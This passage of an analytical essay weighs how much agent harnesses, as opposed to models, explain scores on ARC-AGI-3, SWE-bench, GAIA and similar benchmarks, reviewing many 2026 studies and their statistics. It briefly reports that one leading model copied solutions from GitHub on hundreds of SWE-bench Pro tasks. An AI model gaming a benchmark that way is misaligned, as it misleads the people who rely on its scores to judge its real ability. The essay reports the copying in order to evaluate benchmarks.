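Nobody can correct for the change of games with much confidence. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier, but the ARC Prize testing policy now calls them harder. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores in the official harness, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the others, fit the earlier description. If Opus 5 also scored 1.7 times as high on the public games, its baseline there would be about 51%, and the gain from either harness would be closer to 49 points than 70. If the newer description is right, the gain could be more than 70 points. Running Opus 5 on the public games in the official harness would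 measure this baseline directly.

Even with a correct baseline, we would still need to know what the harnesses contained. Their developers could play the public games while building them. Strands presents its harness as the one its customers use every day, but its entry also included tools and prompts adapted from PRO-LONG, which researchers had developed for this benchmark. Like Symbolica's entry, it used a general toolkit but was partly specific to the benchmark.

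Other harnesses had also scored above 95% on the public set. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where most scores are self-reported, lists Retrodict at 99.9% on 19 July, five days before Opus 5 came out, so a nearly perfect score did not require that model. It also lists 95.3% for ARC Prize's own "Human Intelligence Harness", into which the foundation deliberately built as much human knowledge as possible. Yet OpenClaw, a general agent that ARC Prize had adapted to the games in May, scored only 5.2%, even with memory and the ability to run code.

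The leaderboard doesn't name the underlying models, so OpenClaw's low score could equally result from a weaker model, and comparing it with the others isn't a good guide to which harness features matter. Several systems have scored about 100%, so scores on the public games can no longer be used to tell which of them has the better harness. The AVO and Strands results establish that Opus 5 can work out all 25 public games when it has a good record of its moves and can run code, which few people would have guessed from a score of 30.2%.

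### The results in December 2026

By December, models from several companies scored at or near the maximum. ARC Prize lists 100.00% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 97.46% for Gemini 4 Argon.

The list gives one score for each model without naming the harness. It still includes scores from before the Provider Adapter existed, such as Opus 5's 30.16% and GPT-5.6's 7.78%. A reader going down the column will see OpenAI's models jump from 7.78% in July to 99.95% in September, even though those two scores come from different harnesses. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that results come from one harness or the other, and the testing policy commits ARC Prize to labeling each result. The summary list should also name the harness beside each score.

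The foundation announced the results of its annual competition on 4 December. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports scores in the Standard harness for three of the leading models. The Provider Adapter scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon match the ones on ARC Prize's list, so the figure listed for Fable 5.2 is very likely an adapter score too:

| Model | Provider Adapter | Standard harness | Difference in points |
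|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% | 29.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% | 16.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% | 47.7 |

The order of the top two models depends on the harness. Astra leads by two points with the provider's features, while Fable 5.2 leads by 11 in the Standard harness. Fable 5.2 and Argon are nearly tied with their own companies' features and 31 points apart without them. A likely reason is that Fable 5.2 writes better notes for itself, so it loses less when the harness keeps only those notes. This difference between the models is real but will hardly matter to a customer who leaves the provider's features on.

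Three models score so close to 100% with the Provider Adapter that their results on these games no longer distinguish them. Scores with the Standard harness still separate the models, which is a reason to keep it whether or not future AI systems ought to manage without help.

The competition produced evidence that an engineered system can cope with unseen games. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. Entrants may prepare for the benchmark as much as they like, but ARC Prize scores them on the fully private games, and the winning systems have to run offline. In June, Tufa Labs had led with a system it called "The Duck", which ARC Prize describes as a small open model that plays by writing and running Python, much as in the Duke harness. If the final entry worked similarly, a small model with software made for this kind of game did well on games its developers had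 never seen. Showing that the software was general would still require a test on another kind of problem.

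## Experiments that change the harness and keep the model

The ARC-AGI-3 scores come from one set of puzzle games. Researchers have also compared harnesses on more ordinary work, mostly programming and research questions, by giving the same model the same tasks in each harness. Some found gaps of more than 30 points, and others found no difference they could distinguish from chance. Much of the disagreement comes from which harnesses they compared and how they summarised the scores.

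### Studies that found large gaps

The largest gaps come from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), a project led from Princeton University. It reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. On two benchmarks, the researchers compared a harness written for the benchmark with their own general-purpose one. The specialised harness did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers.

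Zhang and colleagues list two more gaps from this leaderboard besides the 34-point gap for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12% in the general-purpose harness, and o4-mini lost nearly 48 points. These gaps show that a harness built for one kind of task can help a great deal, but we can learn much less from them about how two good general-purpose harnesses would compare.

In one example, Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the effect of the harness with results from a web-browsing benchmark. GPT-5 in a harness called SeeAct cost $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost $1,577, with accuracy only two points apart. The model changed along with the harness, so part of the ninefold difference in cost may come from the models and their prices.

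Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out a striking result afterwards. GAIA consists of questions for a general assistant that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models on 139 questions, with three attempts at each, in three harnesses:

- ReAct: a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again.
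- Planner-actor-rater: the model plays three roles, dividing up the task, doing the work and reviewing it.
- Planner-then-executor: the model writes a plan without using tools, then carries it out in a fresh context.

The table gives the gap in points between each model's best and worst harness on the 86 harder questions. A software fault on Anthropic's side ended many of the Claude runs early, so Starace calculated the gaps with and without those runs.

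| Model | Faulty runs counted as wrong | Faulty runs left out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |

Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in the planner-actor-rater harness, and this 28-point gap is the study's headline figure. Leaving out the faulty runs is reasonable, because the fault had nothing to do with planning or reviewing. However, the fault occurred when an agent fetched a web page, so the remaining questions may need less browsing and be easier for that reason. The true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

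A more serious problem, which Starace acknowledges, is that ReAct had different tools from the other two harnesses, with a browser in place of web search and no text editor. Opus gained about equally from both planning harnesses, so the gain could have come from the tools they shared or from planning in general. Haiku provides a cleaner comparison. On the easier questions, it did significantly worse in planner-then-executor (22.6%) than in planner-actor-rater, which had the same tools.

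Starace also reports that the interval for GPT-5.5's 6-point gap excludes zero, but this means little because the gap is the best score minus the worst, which can't be negative and will almost always be positive by chance alone. Comparing two named harnesses avoids this problem. Planner-actor-rater beat ReAct by 14 points with Opus (95% interval 6 to 22), even with the faulty runs counted as wrong. Its lead with GPT-5.5 was only 1.6 points, which could easily be chance.

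Zhang and colleagues also cite Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of long programming tasks, in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. The scores come from a leaderboard kept by the company Morph. Six leading models' scores spanned 4.9 points in the standardised harness, so changing Opus's harness made about twice as much difference as changing the model. If both Opus runs covered all 731 public tasks, the 9.5-point gap between them is more than three times its standard error and very unlikely to be due to chance.

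The gap could still have causes other than a better design. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit and repair of this benchmark. One leading model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved only 237 of those tasks when GitHub was blocked. A harness with web access can therefore raise a model's score without helping it program. Such copying may or may not have affected the two scores for Opus 4.5.

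*How good is your harness?*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, uses a statistical method to separate the effects of models and harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Choosing the best harness improved results about as much as choosing the best model, and some harnesses suited some models better than others. Guo and colleagues analysed the benchmark's public leaderboard and also found large gaps between harnesses running the same model, well beyond the standard errors of most entries. But they concluded that agents still need a strong model. Teams on a public leaderboard choose which models and harnesses to pair and how much work to put into them, so some of the gap may reflect differences in the teams' effort.

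Recent coding studies have also found large gaps between harnesses running the same model. In *OS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on moving software from one operating system to another, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 10 of 91 Linux tasks in SWE-agent and 21 in OpenHands. *Pairing Matters* (2026) compared 18 combinations of lightweight harnesses and models and found that the same model's score could differ by up to 44 points depending on the harness. In both studies, the best harness depended on the model.

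### Studies that found small or uncertain effects

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) of Shandong University swapped harnesses and also reran the same model in the same harness with nothing changed, which shows how much scores vary by chance. Most earlier studies lacked this control.

One experiment ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. OpenCode is an open-source coding agent with a full set of tools, and mini-SWE-agent is a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line. The main tasks came from SWE-bench Verified. On the 45 hardest, a rerun typically changed 13% of the outcomes between pass and fail. Changing the harness also typically changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%. Averaged over the seven models, the harnesses' scores were within 1.5 points of each other.

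The more convincing result comes from 445 other tasks, which four of the models attempted. The average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent was 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. That interval is narrow enough to rule out a large average difference for these models and this kind of work.

Scores for individual pairings of model and harness could still differ a great deal. With Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses. When a response hit the length limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode ended the run. This happened in 34 OpenCode runs, 33 of which failed. Raising the limit increased passes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, which is consistent with the limit explaining OpenCode's lower score but doesn't prove it. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode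 led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks but by less than two on the larger set.

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested the common belief that a company's own harness gets the most out of its models. It ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's agent toolkit, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's, and both in deepagents, a harness that works with models from many companies. The 80 tasks were either private or newer than the models' training data. Compared with deepagents, Opus did 1.25 points worse in Anthropic's toolkit (95% interval −10.0 to +7.5), and GPT-5.5 did 1.25 points better in OpenAI's (−4.4 to +6.9).

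The intervals are wide enough to allow a sizeable effect in either direction, so these averages do not establish that the harness hardly matters. The choice of tasks also affects the averages. Arjmandi deliberately included all 24 tasks on which the two companies' agents had disagreed in a trial run, so such tasks made up 30% of the test instead of 9%.

The average for Opus also combines two opposite results. Anthropic's harness was 9.0 points worse on 61 tasks from real software projects and 23.7 points better on 19 contest problems. With equal numbers of each kind of task, it would have been about seven points better overall. Arjmandi had planned to look for differences between kinds of task but chose this split after seeing the data, and rightly calls for a new study to confirm it.

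Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. The gaps in pass rate ranged from zero to eight points, and only the largest came close to statistical significance. (The paper's breakdown of failures gives slightly different counts of solved tasks, which would make the largest gap 10 points.) The difference in token use was more striking, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose.

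I doubt the fortyfold gap in token use. With one of the models, Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task and solved 24 of 50, or roughly 13,500 tokens per attempt. Each attempt took about 18 turns, so Goose would have used only about 750 tokens per turn. According to Liu and Han, even mini-SWE-agent sends 800 tokens of fixed instructions at every step, plus the task and the history. Goose's total probably leaves out most of the input that a harness resends at each turn. Vats and Golev mention differences in token accounting as a possible factor, but still treat the gap as robust.

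The first version of Arjmandi's study mistakenly counted some stored input twice for the neutral harness and reported that this harness cost 2.6 times as much per solved task with Opus. The corrected estimate is 1.3 to 1.6 times.

In February 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents on long tasks, compared Claude Code and Codex with its own simpler harnesses. METR's main measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR recalculated the results on many random resamples of the data. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's harness in 50.7% of the resamples, roughly what chance would produce. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's harness in only 14.5%.

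METR's harnesses had a small advantage in this comparison. Preliminary measurements suggested that Opus did better in one of METR's two harnesses and GPT-5 in the other, and METR used the better one for each model's baseline. The commercial harnesses are also designed for a user who checks in now and then, while METR's tasks run without one. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more work, though there was no user to reply. The test is good evidence that METR wasn't badly underestimating these two models by using simple harnesses, but it doesn't show that Claude Code and Codex are no better for everyday programming.

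### What a 0.3% share of variance means

Dan and colleagues found that the harness accounted for only 0.3% of the variance in results on the repaired SWE-bench Pro, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. A factor can account for a tiny share of the variance even when average scores differ greatly, so this result does not necessarily contradict the studies that found large gaps.

The team ran three open-weight models on 642 tasks in three harnesses. These are the percentages they solved:

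| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

The 0.3% refers to variation among 5,778 individual results, each either a pass or a fail. The variance of such results is the pass rate multiplied by the failure rate. The agents passed 93.9% of the time overall, so the total variance is 0.939 × 0.061, or about 0.057.

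The harness's share is calculated from the averages of the three columns, 94.3%, 92.2% and 95.2%, which differ from the overall average by 0.4, −1.7 and 1.3 points. The mean of the squared differences is about 0.00016. Dividing that by 0.057 gives 0.28%, which matches the published 0.29% apart from rounding.

The harness accounts for a small share of the variance in individual results because the gap in success rates is squared. If two harnesses average 50% between them, a gap of 10 points gives a share of 1%, 20 points gives 4% and 30 points gives 9%. Even the 28-point gap for Opus 4.7 on GAIA would account for only about 9%. A company that could raise its agent's success rate from 56% to 84% by changing the harness would still have good reason to do so.

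The same mistake would also make models look unimportant. The model's share in this experiment is only 2.65%, even though Inkling scored about eight points below the other two models on average.

*MedicalHarness* avoids the problem by averaging the scores over tasks before dividing up the variance. Doing the same with the SWE-bench Pro results removes the variation between tasks and most of the luck in single attempts. The model accounts for about 80% of the remaining variance, the harness for 9% and their interaction for 11%. If the interaction counts towards the harness, as it does in *MedicalHarness*, the harness share is 20%, so 0.3% and 20% can both describe the same nine scores.

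Changing the harness changed the score by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The first two differences are small, but neither model had much room to improve. Inkling's difference is large enough to matter when choosing a harness for it.

The remaining 65% of variance, which Dan and colleagues describe as variation from run to run, also includes cases where a harness reliably helps with some tasks and hurts with others. Separating those effects from luck requires repeated attempts, but each combination attempted each task only once.

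*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) instead compares the range of model effects with the range of harness effects across many benchmarks, and finds that the model range is 5.2 times as large. This ratio is easier to interpret than a share of task-level variance, but it also depends on which models and harnesses were sampled.

### Poor harnesses and faulty connections

The best explanation for the largest gaps is that some studies included harnesses that were weak or badly connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which five harnesses running the same model were 27.4 points apart. One of those harnesses scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter (the software that connects it to the tests) and 73.4% with a complete one. Someone who saw only the lower score could have blamed the harness's design.

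Zhang and colleagues tested three models and three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models. The ratio was this high partly because they chose models with very similar scores and included a deliberately weak harness with no retries, no compaction and no way to recover from errors. Leaving out that harness, which few people would use, reduces the ratio to about 3.3. The gap between the remaining two harnesses was 9 points for GLM-5.1, 5 for GPT-5.4 and only 1.5 for Kimi K2.6, so the harness still matters, at least for GLM-5.1.

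Accidental faults are common too. Kapoor and colleagues found that in roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent had run into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. They also had to discard a harness for a customer-service benchmark because its prompt contained examples from the test. In the repaired SWE-bench Pro, Pi and OpenCode sometimes used a different version of a program from the one the grader used, which caused 13 failures.

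*Pairing Matters* may be another case. Its efficiency comparison covers only "iterative configurations", so at least one harness apparently didn't let the model work in a loop. A 44-point gap would be much less surprising if that harness scored lowest.

This explanation also fits the small effects, because Liu and Han tested mature harnesses and checked for technical faults, as did METR. But it doesn't explain why Sonnet 5's results in *OS-Bench* differed between SWE-agent and OpenHands, which are both established harnesses. The model solved twice as many tasks in one as in the other, though the difference was only 11 tasks, so I would want to see it repeated before relying on it.

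### Whether weaker models gain more

A weak model may need a harness to prevent mistakes that a strong model avoids by itself. If so, changing the harness should affect stronger models' scores less. The coding scores mentioned earlier fit this idea, because the harness made a much larger difference to Claude 3.5 Sonnet than to the later Opus models.

*Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026), a blog post from November 2026, uses data from Ramp, a business software company, to test whether stronger models depend less on their own harnesses. Ramp had run coding agents in their own harnesses and in a generic one with only a command line. The post compares how many points each model lost in the generic harness with its score on an index of general ability. GPT-6 Luna, the weakest of the six models the post lists individually, lost 9.8 points, while the much stronger Claude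 Fable 5.2 lost 0.4 and Claude Opus 5.5 gained 3.4.

The evidence for a trend is weak. It comes from only 13 models, and the index accounts for only about 30% of the variation in their losses. The p-value was 0.051, which means that if there were no trend, chance would produce one at least this strong about one time in 20. Even that somewhat overstates the evidence, because micjm noticed the pattern in Ramp's chart before testing it on the same data. There are also clear exceptions. GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have almost the same index score, but Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder lost 0.8.

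*Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?* (Jain, 2026) found a larger difference on a single programming task. GPT-6 Luna and the stronger GPT-6 Sol each tried to build the same web service ten times with extra help and ten times without it. Luna produced an acceptable program in 3 of 10 runs without the help and in all 10 with it. Sol succeeded every time either way, and the help made its runs about seven times as expensive.

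Luna's improvement is too large to plausibly be luck. But "harness" means something different here, since both versions ran in Codex and the extra help was detailed specifications and test feedback. Sol also had no room to improve, so the experiment can't show how the same help would affect it on a harder task.

Starace's study is the best evidence against the idea that stronger models depend less on the harness, because Starace predicted this and tested it directly. With faulty runs excluded, the prediction held for the Claude models on the easier questions, where the gap was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, Opus had the largest gap of the three. A strong model may be better able to use a harness that divides up a difficult task, and have little to gain on an easy one.

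How much credit the harness seems to deserve can depend on how success is defined. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. When a score of 80% on a task counted as success, stronger models varied much less between harnesses (correlation −0.73). When only a perfect score counted, that pattern disappeared (+0.16). The simplest interpretation is that strong models vary less on tests they have nearly mastered. On harder tests, a strong model can still gain a lot from a better harness.

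### Unequal budgets

A harness may look better because it gives the model more time, turns or text, which matters most when these are tightly limited. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) compared two versions of one harness on 169 coding tasks with a context window of only 20,480 tokens. The improved version solved 72 tasks and the other solved 43. With a much larger window, the two versions got similar results on two of the three benchmarks. A study that gives every model plenty of context could therefore miss the main benefit of a harness that manages context well.

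Unequal limits may also explain the largest gap in Vats and Golev's study. Goose stopped after 40 turns, while OpenCode had only a time limit. With the model MiniMax M2.5, Goose completed four fewer tasks than OpenCode and failed eight because it ran out of turns. If a higher limit had let Goose complete half of those eight, the gap would have disappeared.

In Arjmandi's study, giving both harnesses the same 20-minute limit may have hidden a difference between them. Opus reached the limit in 32 of 160 runs with the neutral harness, compared with one run with Anthropic's. Eleven of the 32 had already produced a correct program when time ran out. Some of the other 21 might have succeeded with more time, which would have put the neutral harness further ahead. The near-tie therefore applies to agents with 20 minutes per task.

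Larger budgets don't always help. METR quadrupled the token limit for Opus in Claude Code, and the estimated time horizon barely changed. When Liu and Han gave OpenCode the same time limit as Claude Code on the hardest tasks with Qwen3.8-27B, the number of passes changed by only one. Unequal budgets explain some of the gaps, but researchers need to check whether the agents were reaching the limits.

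### Chance

An unchanged agent's score varies from run to run. Liu and Han cite a study in which the scores from ten runs of the same model in the same harness on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to six points. Many published gains from harnesses are smaller than that.

In their first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant. A team that had made only the second run could have published the 3.4-point gap as a harness effect.

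Comparing many harnesses makes this problem worse. Suppose five equally good harnesses each run once, and each one's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, about the lowest in that study of repeated runs. The highest score will exceed the lowest by 3.5 points on average. Agents' Last Exam, another benchmark that Liu and Han discuss, found a gap of 4.9 points between five harnesses, mostly from single runs, and chance could account for most of that gap.

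Small studies can also miss real effects. Liu and Han estimate that with 45 tasks they would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time, while with 445 tasks they could detect a difference of about five points four times out of five. So a harness may help quite a lot even when a small study finds no significant difference. But chance can't plausibly produce the gaps of 30 points or more.

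### Tuning by the company that makes the model

Li and colleagues found no consistent tendency for models to do best in their makers' harnesses, but in Ramp's data, 12 of 13 models did better in their makers' harnesses than in a generic one. The exception was Opus 5.5. This result would be very unlikely by chance if the models were independent, but several come from the same companies and may share a harness.

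Liu and Han's results don't fit this pattern. Their generic harness, mini-SWE-agent, also had only a command line, yet it did about as well as Claude Code on average. Claude Code led by about two points with Opus 5.5 on the larger set of tasks, whereas Ramp found that the generic harness led by 3.4 points. DeepSeek's own harness did no better with a DeepSeek model than the three outside harnesses did. In *OS-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 24 tasks in OpenHands and 18 in Claude Code. Claude Code was the best harness for two of OpenAI's models.

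A company's harness may still lower the scores of other companies' models. *ShellBench* (2026) ran eleven models in five harnesses on everyday tasks. OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, barely changed how the models compared, but Claude Code changed their scores more than any other harness. In Claude Code, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 8.2 points below its average and Muse Wonder scored 9.2 below. A study that tests many companies' models in Claude Code will therefore tend to find larger gaps than one that tests only Claude.

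Tuning can have a much stronger effect when developers train a model on records of work in one harness. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which such models lost up to 29 points when moved to another harness, while the original models varied far less.

### Striking gaps get more attention

A 28-point gap attracts more attention than a 1.25-point gap, and a company selling a harness has a reason to publish its successes. Nobody seems to have measured how much this distorts the published results. Several recent papers do report small effects, so at least some of these findings get published.

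Selection within papers is easier to see. Abstracts and summaries often report the largest gap as "up to" some figure, and the largest of many comparisons is usually partly due to luck. Starace's abstract highlights the 28-point gap, although the median gap on the harder questions was 14 points when faulty runs were counted as wrong. Zhang and colleagues collected examples to support their argument that harnesses are often more important than models, so the gains they list can't be used to estimate the typical effect.

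Repeating some of the most striking experiments would help more than collecting more examples. Opus 4.7 could attempt the 86 harder GAIA questions again in all three of Starace's harnesses, this time with the same tools in each and without the software fault. Three attempts at each question in each harness would take 774 runs, which would probably cost less than $1,000, based on the costs Starace reports.

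## When the model writes its own tools

In most of the cases so far, people wrote the tools and the model used them. But a model that can run code can also write its own tools, such as a program that keeps a map or finds a route. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) distinguishes the model's own abilities from the infrastructure the system provides and the code the agent creates while it works. If people supply only a general-purpose computer, the model has written everything in the system that is specific to the task, and it seems natural to credit the model.

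### Opus 5 with a general computer

In August 2026, Jeremy Berman let Claude Opus 5 play the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games in a plain coding environment. The model scored 96.2% in a single attempt. It wrote 269 programs as it played, about 11 per game. Its official score, on other games and without tools, was 30.2%.

Berman had built much more elaborate systems before. ARC Prize lists two, both for the older, static ARC puzzles, and both used an evolutionary search to improve what a model had written. *Kepler* (2026), a paper on another ARC-AGI-3 system, describes Berman's new software, arc-code, in its references as "a minimal 11-line scaffold". That counts only what Berman added, and the model ran inside Claude Code, a product that Anthropic's engineers have spent a long time improving.

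The result doesn't seem to depend on Berman's exact prompt. *I Played ARC-AGI-3 With My Own Method* (Kai, 2026) describes a test with the same model and sandboxes but a new prompt. Kai, the AI assistant of the writer Daniel Miessler, ran the test itself. The agents won 18 of the 25 games and cleared 90% of the levels. The other seven games ended when the free sandbox shut down after an hour. The new prompt contained no game rules, but it gave advice on method, such as stating each belief with a test that could refute it. Every agent also received a twelve-line note about the interface.

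GPT-5.6 Sol's scores in comparable setups vary more. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) cites 61.1% for Sol in Codex as OpenAI ships it. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports 96.15% for Sol without notes from earlier runs, in a harness made by the software company Agno. That harness gave Sol a Python session already loaded with the history of its run, and a place to store what it had learned. These were separate experiments, so the 35-point gap could have several causes, but the preloaded history is an obvious candidate.

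### What a log is worth

In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the value of such a history directly. They took ordinary coding agents, which could already run code and save files, and had the harness write every action and the resulting board to a text file that the agent could search. The prompt is only about 30 lines long.

The log raised scores on the public games by 15.7 to 21.0 points, depending on the model. With GPT-5.5, PRO-LONG scored 41.2% and a rival harness scored 45.1%, but the rival's prompt was about 600 lines long and included instructions to build a simulator of each game. PRO-LONG also used far fewer tokens.

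The model could have saved everything in the log itself. The agents without the log kept notes and copies of boards, but evidently not well enough. The people who thought of keeping a complete record therefore deserve part of the credit for those 15 to 21 points, although keeping one requires no knowledge of the games.

The models still had to make use of the log. They did better when they could search it with code than when they could only read it, and extra note-taking tools added little. In one game, Claude Fable 5 wrote a simulator, replayed its recorded moves through it and compared the predicted boards with the real ones. It then revised a rule it had got wrong.

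GPT-6 Astra built more in the same harness. ARC Prize found that the model wrote programs to read the board, models of how each game worked, search algorithms and planners. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a pathfinding program. It later added programs for combat and patrolling guards, and another to check its predictions against what happened. For some of the longer games, it wrote a small library of code.

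Astra also made something like a tool without running code. In its notes, it developed a shorthand in which a few symbols recorded the length of a mechanism or a planned sequence of changes. It got its near-perfect scores in the Provider Adapter without a code interpreter, so it didn't need one for games of this kind. We can't tell whether Opus 5 needed one, because its official run lacked both the provider's memory features and the ability to run code, and either could account for much of its improvement in Berman's setup.

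*Tycho* (2026), by Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, describes a system whose developers specified more of the method. The model keeps one growing conversation for each game. It may also request an executable simulator of the game, which the system checks against past observations and uses for planning. Tycho scored 100% on the public games at a cost of $2,986. The developers came up with the idea of checking a simulator against past observations, and they chose among four versions by trying them on all 25 public games. The model still had to discover the rules of each game and decide whether a simulator was worth building.

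### Whether self-made tools are the model's achievement

The argument for crediting the model is that a program it writes is its own output, just as a move is. When a Pokémon team supplied A* search, a person had recognised that the problem was finding routes and picked a suitable algorithm. Astra did both itself when it wrote a maze solver, and it also had to detect when the solver no longer fitted the game.

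Access to a general computer also doesn't explain why some models do so much better with it than others. Lehmann and Vahdati cite a score of 42.83% on the public games for plain Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, less than half of Opus 5's score in Berman's setup. The two setups weren't identical, but the gap is large, and Claude Code contains no knowledge of these games that could have helped in either case.

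This argument is convincing if the claim is that Opus 5 can solve unfamiliar puzzles when it has a computer. It doesn't show that the model could plan the same moves in its own reasoning, because a search program may have done the planning. The model deserves credit for writing that program, but a programmer who writes a chess engine isn't necessarily good at chess.

Comparisons with people are harder to defend. A program can try thousands of sequences in a simulator without using a move, whereas ARC Prize's human testers had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad. They also attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, so even with a laptop, few could have written a useful simulator in the roughly ten minutes they had for each game.

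Another objection is that people chose the environment and the feedback, even if they wrote none of the tools. ARC-AGI-3 suits a programmer very well. Software can read its small grid exactly, and the same action in the same position always has the same effect, so a correct simulator will predict the result of every later move. A model that plays Pokémon from screenshots has no exact record of the game's state, and it would have to work out what the picture showed before it could simulate anything.

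Writing programs is a general skill, but it helps most where the world is simple enough to put into a program. Results from the dungeon game NetHack, where a single game can take more than 10,000 actions and death is permanent, suggest how much that simplicity matters. PRO-LONG's log raised scores there to as much as 2.2 times those of the same coding agent without it, so the approach can help outside puzzles too. But its best episode still reached only 40.8% on a scale of progress towards winning.

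The public games had also been available for four months when Anthropic released Opus 5. Kai acknowledges that the model's training data may have included them, and an audit of the sandbox could not detect that.

### Harnesses improved between tasks

A model's success at writing programs during a game is weak evidence that it can build a good harness in advance, because the harness has to work on tasks the model has never seen. A program written during a game only has to work in that game, and the model can throw it away afterwards.

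Lehmann and Vahdati tested the second ability. Each model worked in OpenCode, which stayed the same throughout, and had to write a complete harness for ARC-AGI-3. It started with a description of the game interface and a way for its code to call the model. It then revised the harness twice without human help, each time using records of the harness playing five public games. Every version also played the other 20 public games, but the model never saw those results. The study tested nine combinations of model and reasoning effort three times each. This produced 27 harnesses, each in three versions, and the 81 versions made 2,025 game runs in total.

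The two revisions raised the average score by 8.42 points on the five practice games but by only 2.80 on the other 20, from 24.5% to 27.3%. The 95% interval for the smaller gain runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the revisions may have done nothing for those 20 games or may have helped a fair amount. The study could reliably detect only average changes of about 6.5 points or more. There is better evidence that the revisions helped more on the practice games than on the others, since the difference between the two gains was 5.62 points, with an interval from 1.78 to 9.77.

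Some individual scores changed much more than the averages. One of Sol's harnesses rose from 20% to 54%, while another fell from 44% to 22%. In the one that fell, Sol had replaced linked calls and compaction with separate calls that carried over only a short notebook. The features it removed were much like the two settings that tripled its score in OpenAI's experiment, though Lehmann and Vahdati caution that other parts of the harness changed too. The cost per game also fell, from $31 to $7. The researchers had instructed the models to use computation economically, which may well have influenced Sol's worst design decision, even though Sol wrote the harness itself.

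The models replaced the previous version in all 54 revisions, although they were free to keep it. Lehmann and Vahdati calculated that keeping whichever version did best on the practice games would have raised the gain to 4.53 points (0.81 to 8.68). They devised this rule after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test. If it works, part of the credit for the extra gain will belong to whoever added the rule.

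In the study, Opus 5 at its higher effort setting averaged about 40% on the 20 games using harnesses it had built for itself, compared with 96.2% on all 25 in Berman's result, where it could write programs during play. The self-built harnesses relied mostly on code written beforehand and called the model only about 18 times per game, while Tycho's reported total works out at roughly 600 calls per game. Opus 5 seems to have been much better at programming for a game it was playing than for games it had not yet seen, though the instruction to save money may account for part of the difference.

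### A benchmark with larger gains

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Evo-Bench* that models could improve a harness by much more. In the benchmark, published in August, one model edits the harness that another model uses. In the main experiment, the second model is always DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so a better score has to come from the harness. The starting harness is little more than a command line. The editing model has up to 20 rounds and 48 hours to improve it on 160 practice tasks, and the finished version is then tested on 448 different tasks.

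| Harness for DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Search | Office work | General tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| Edited by GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| Edited by Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
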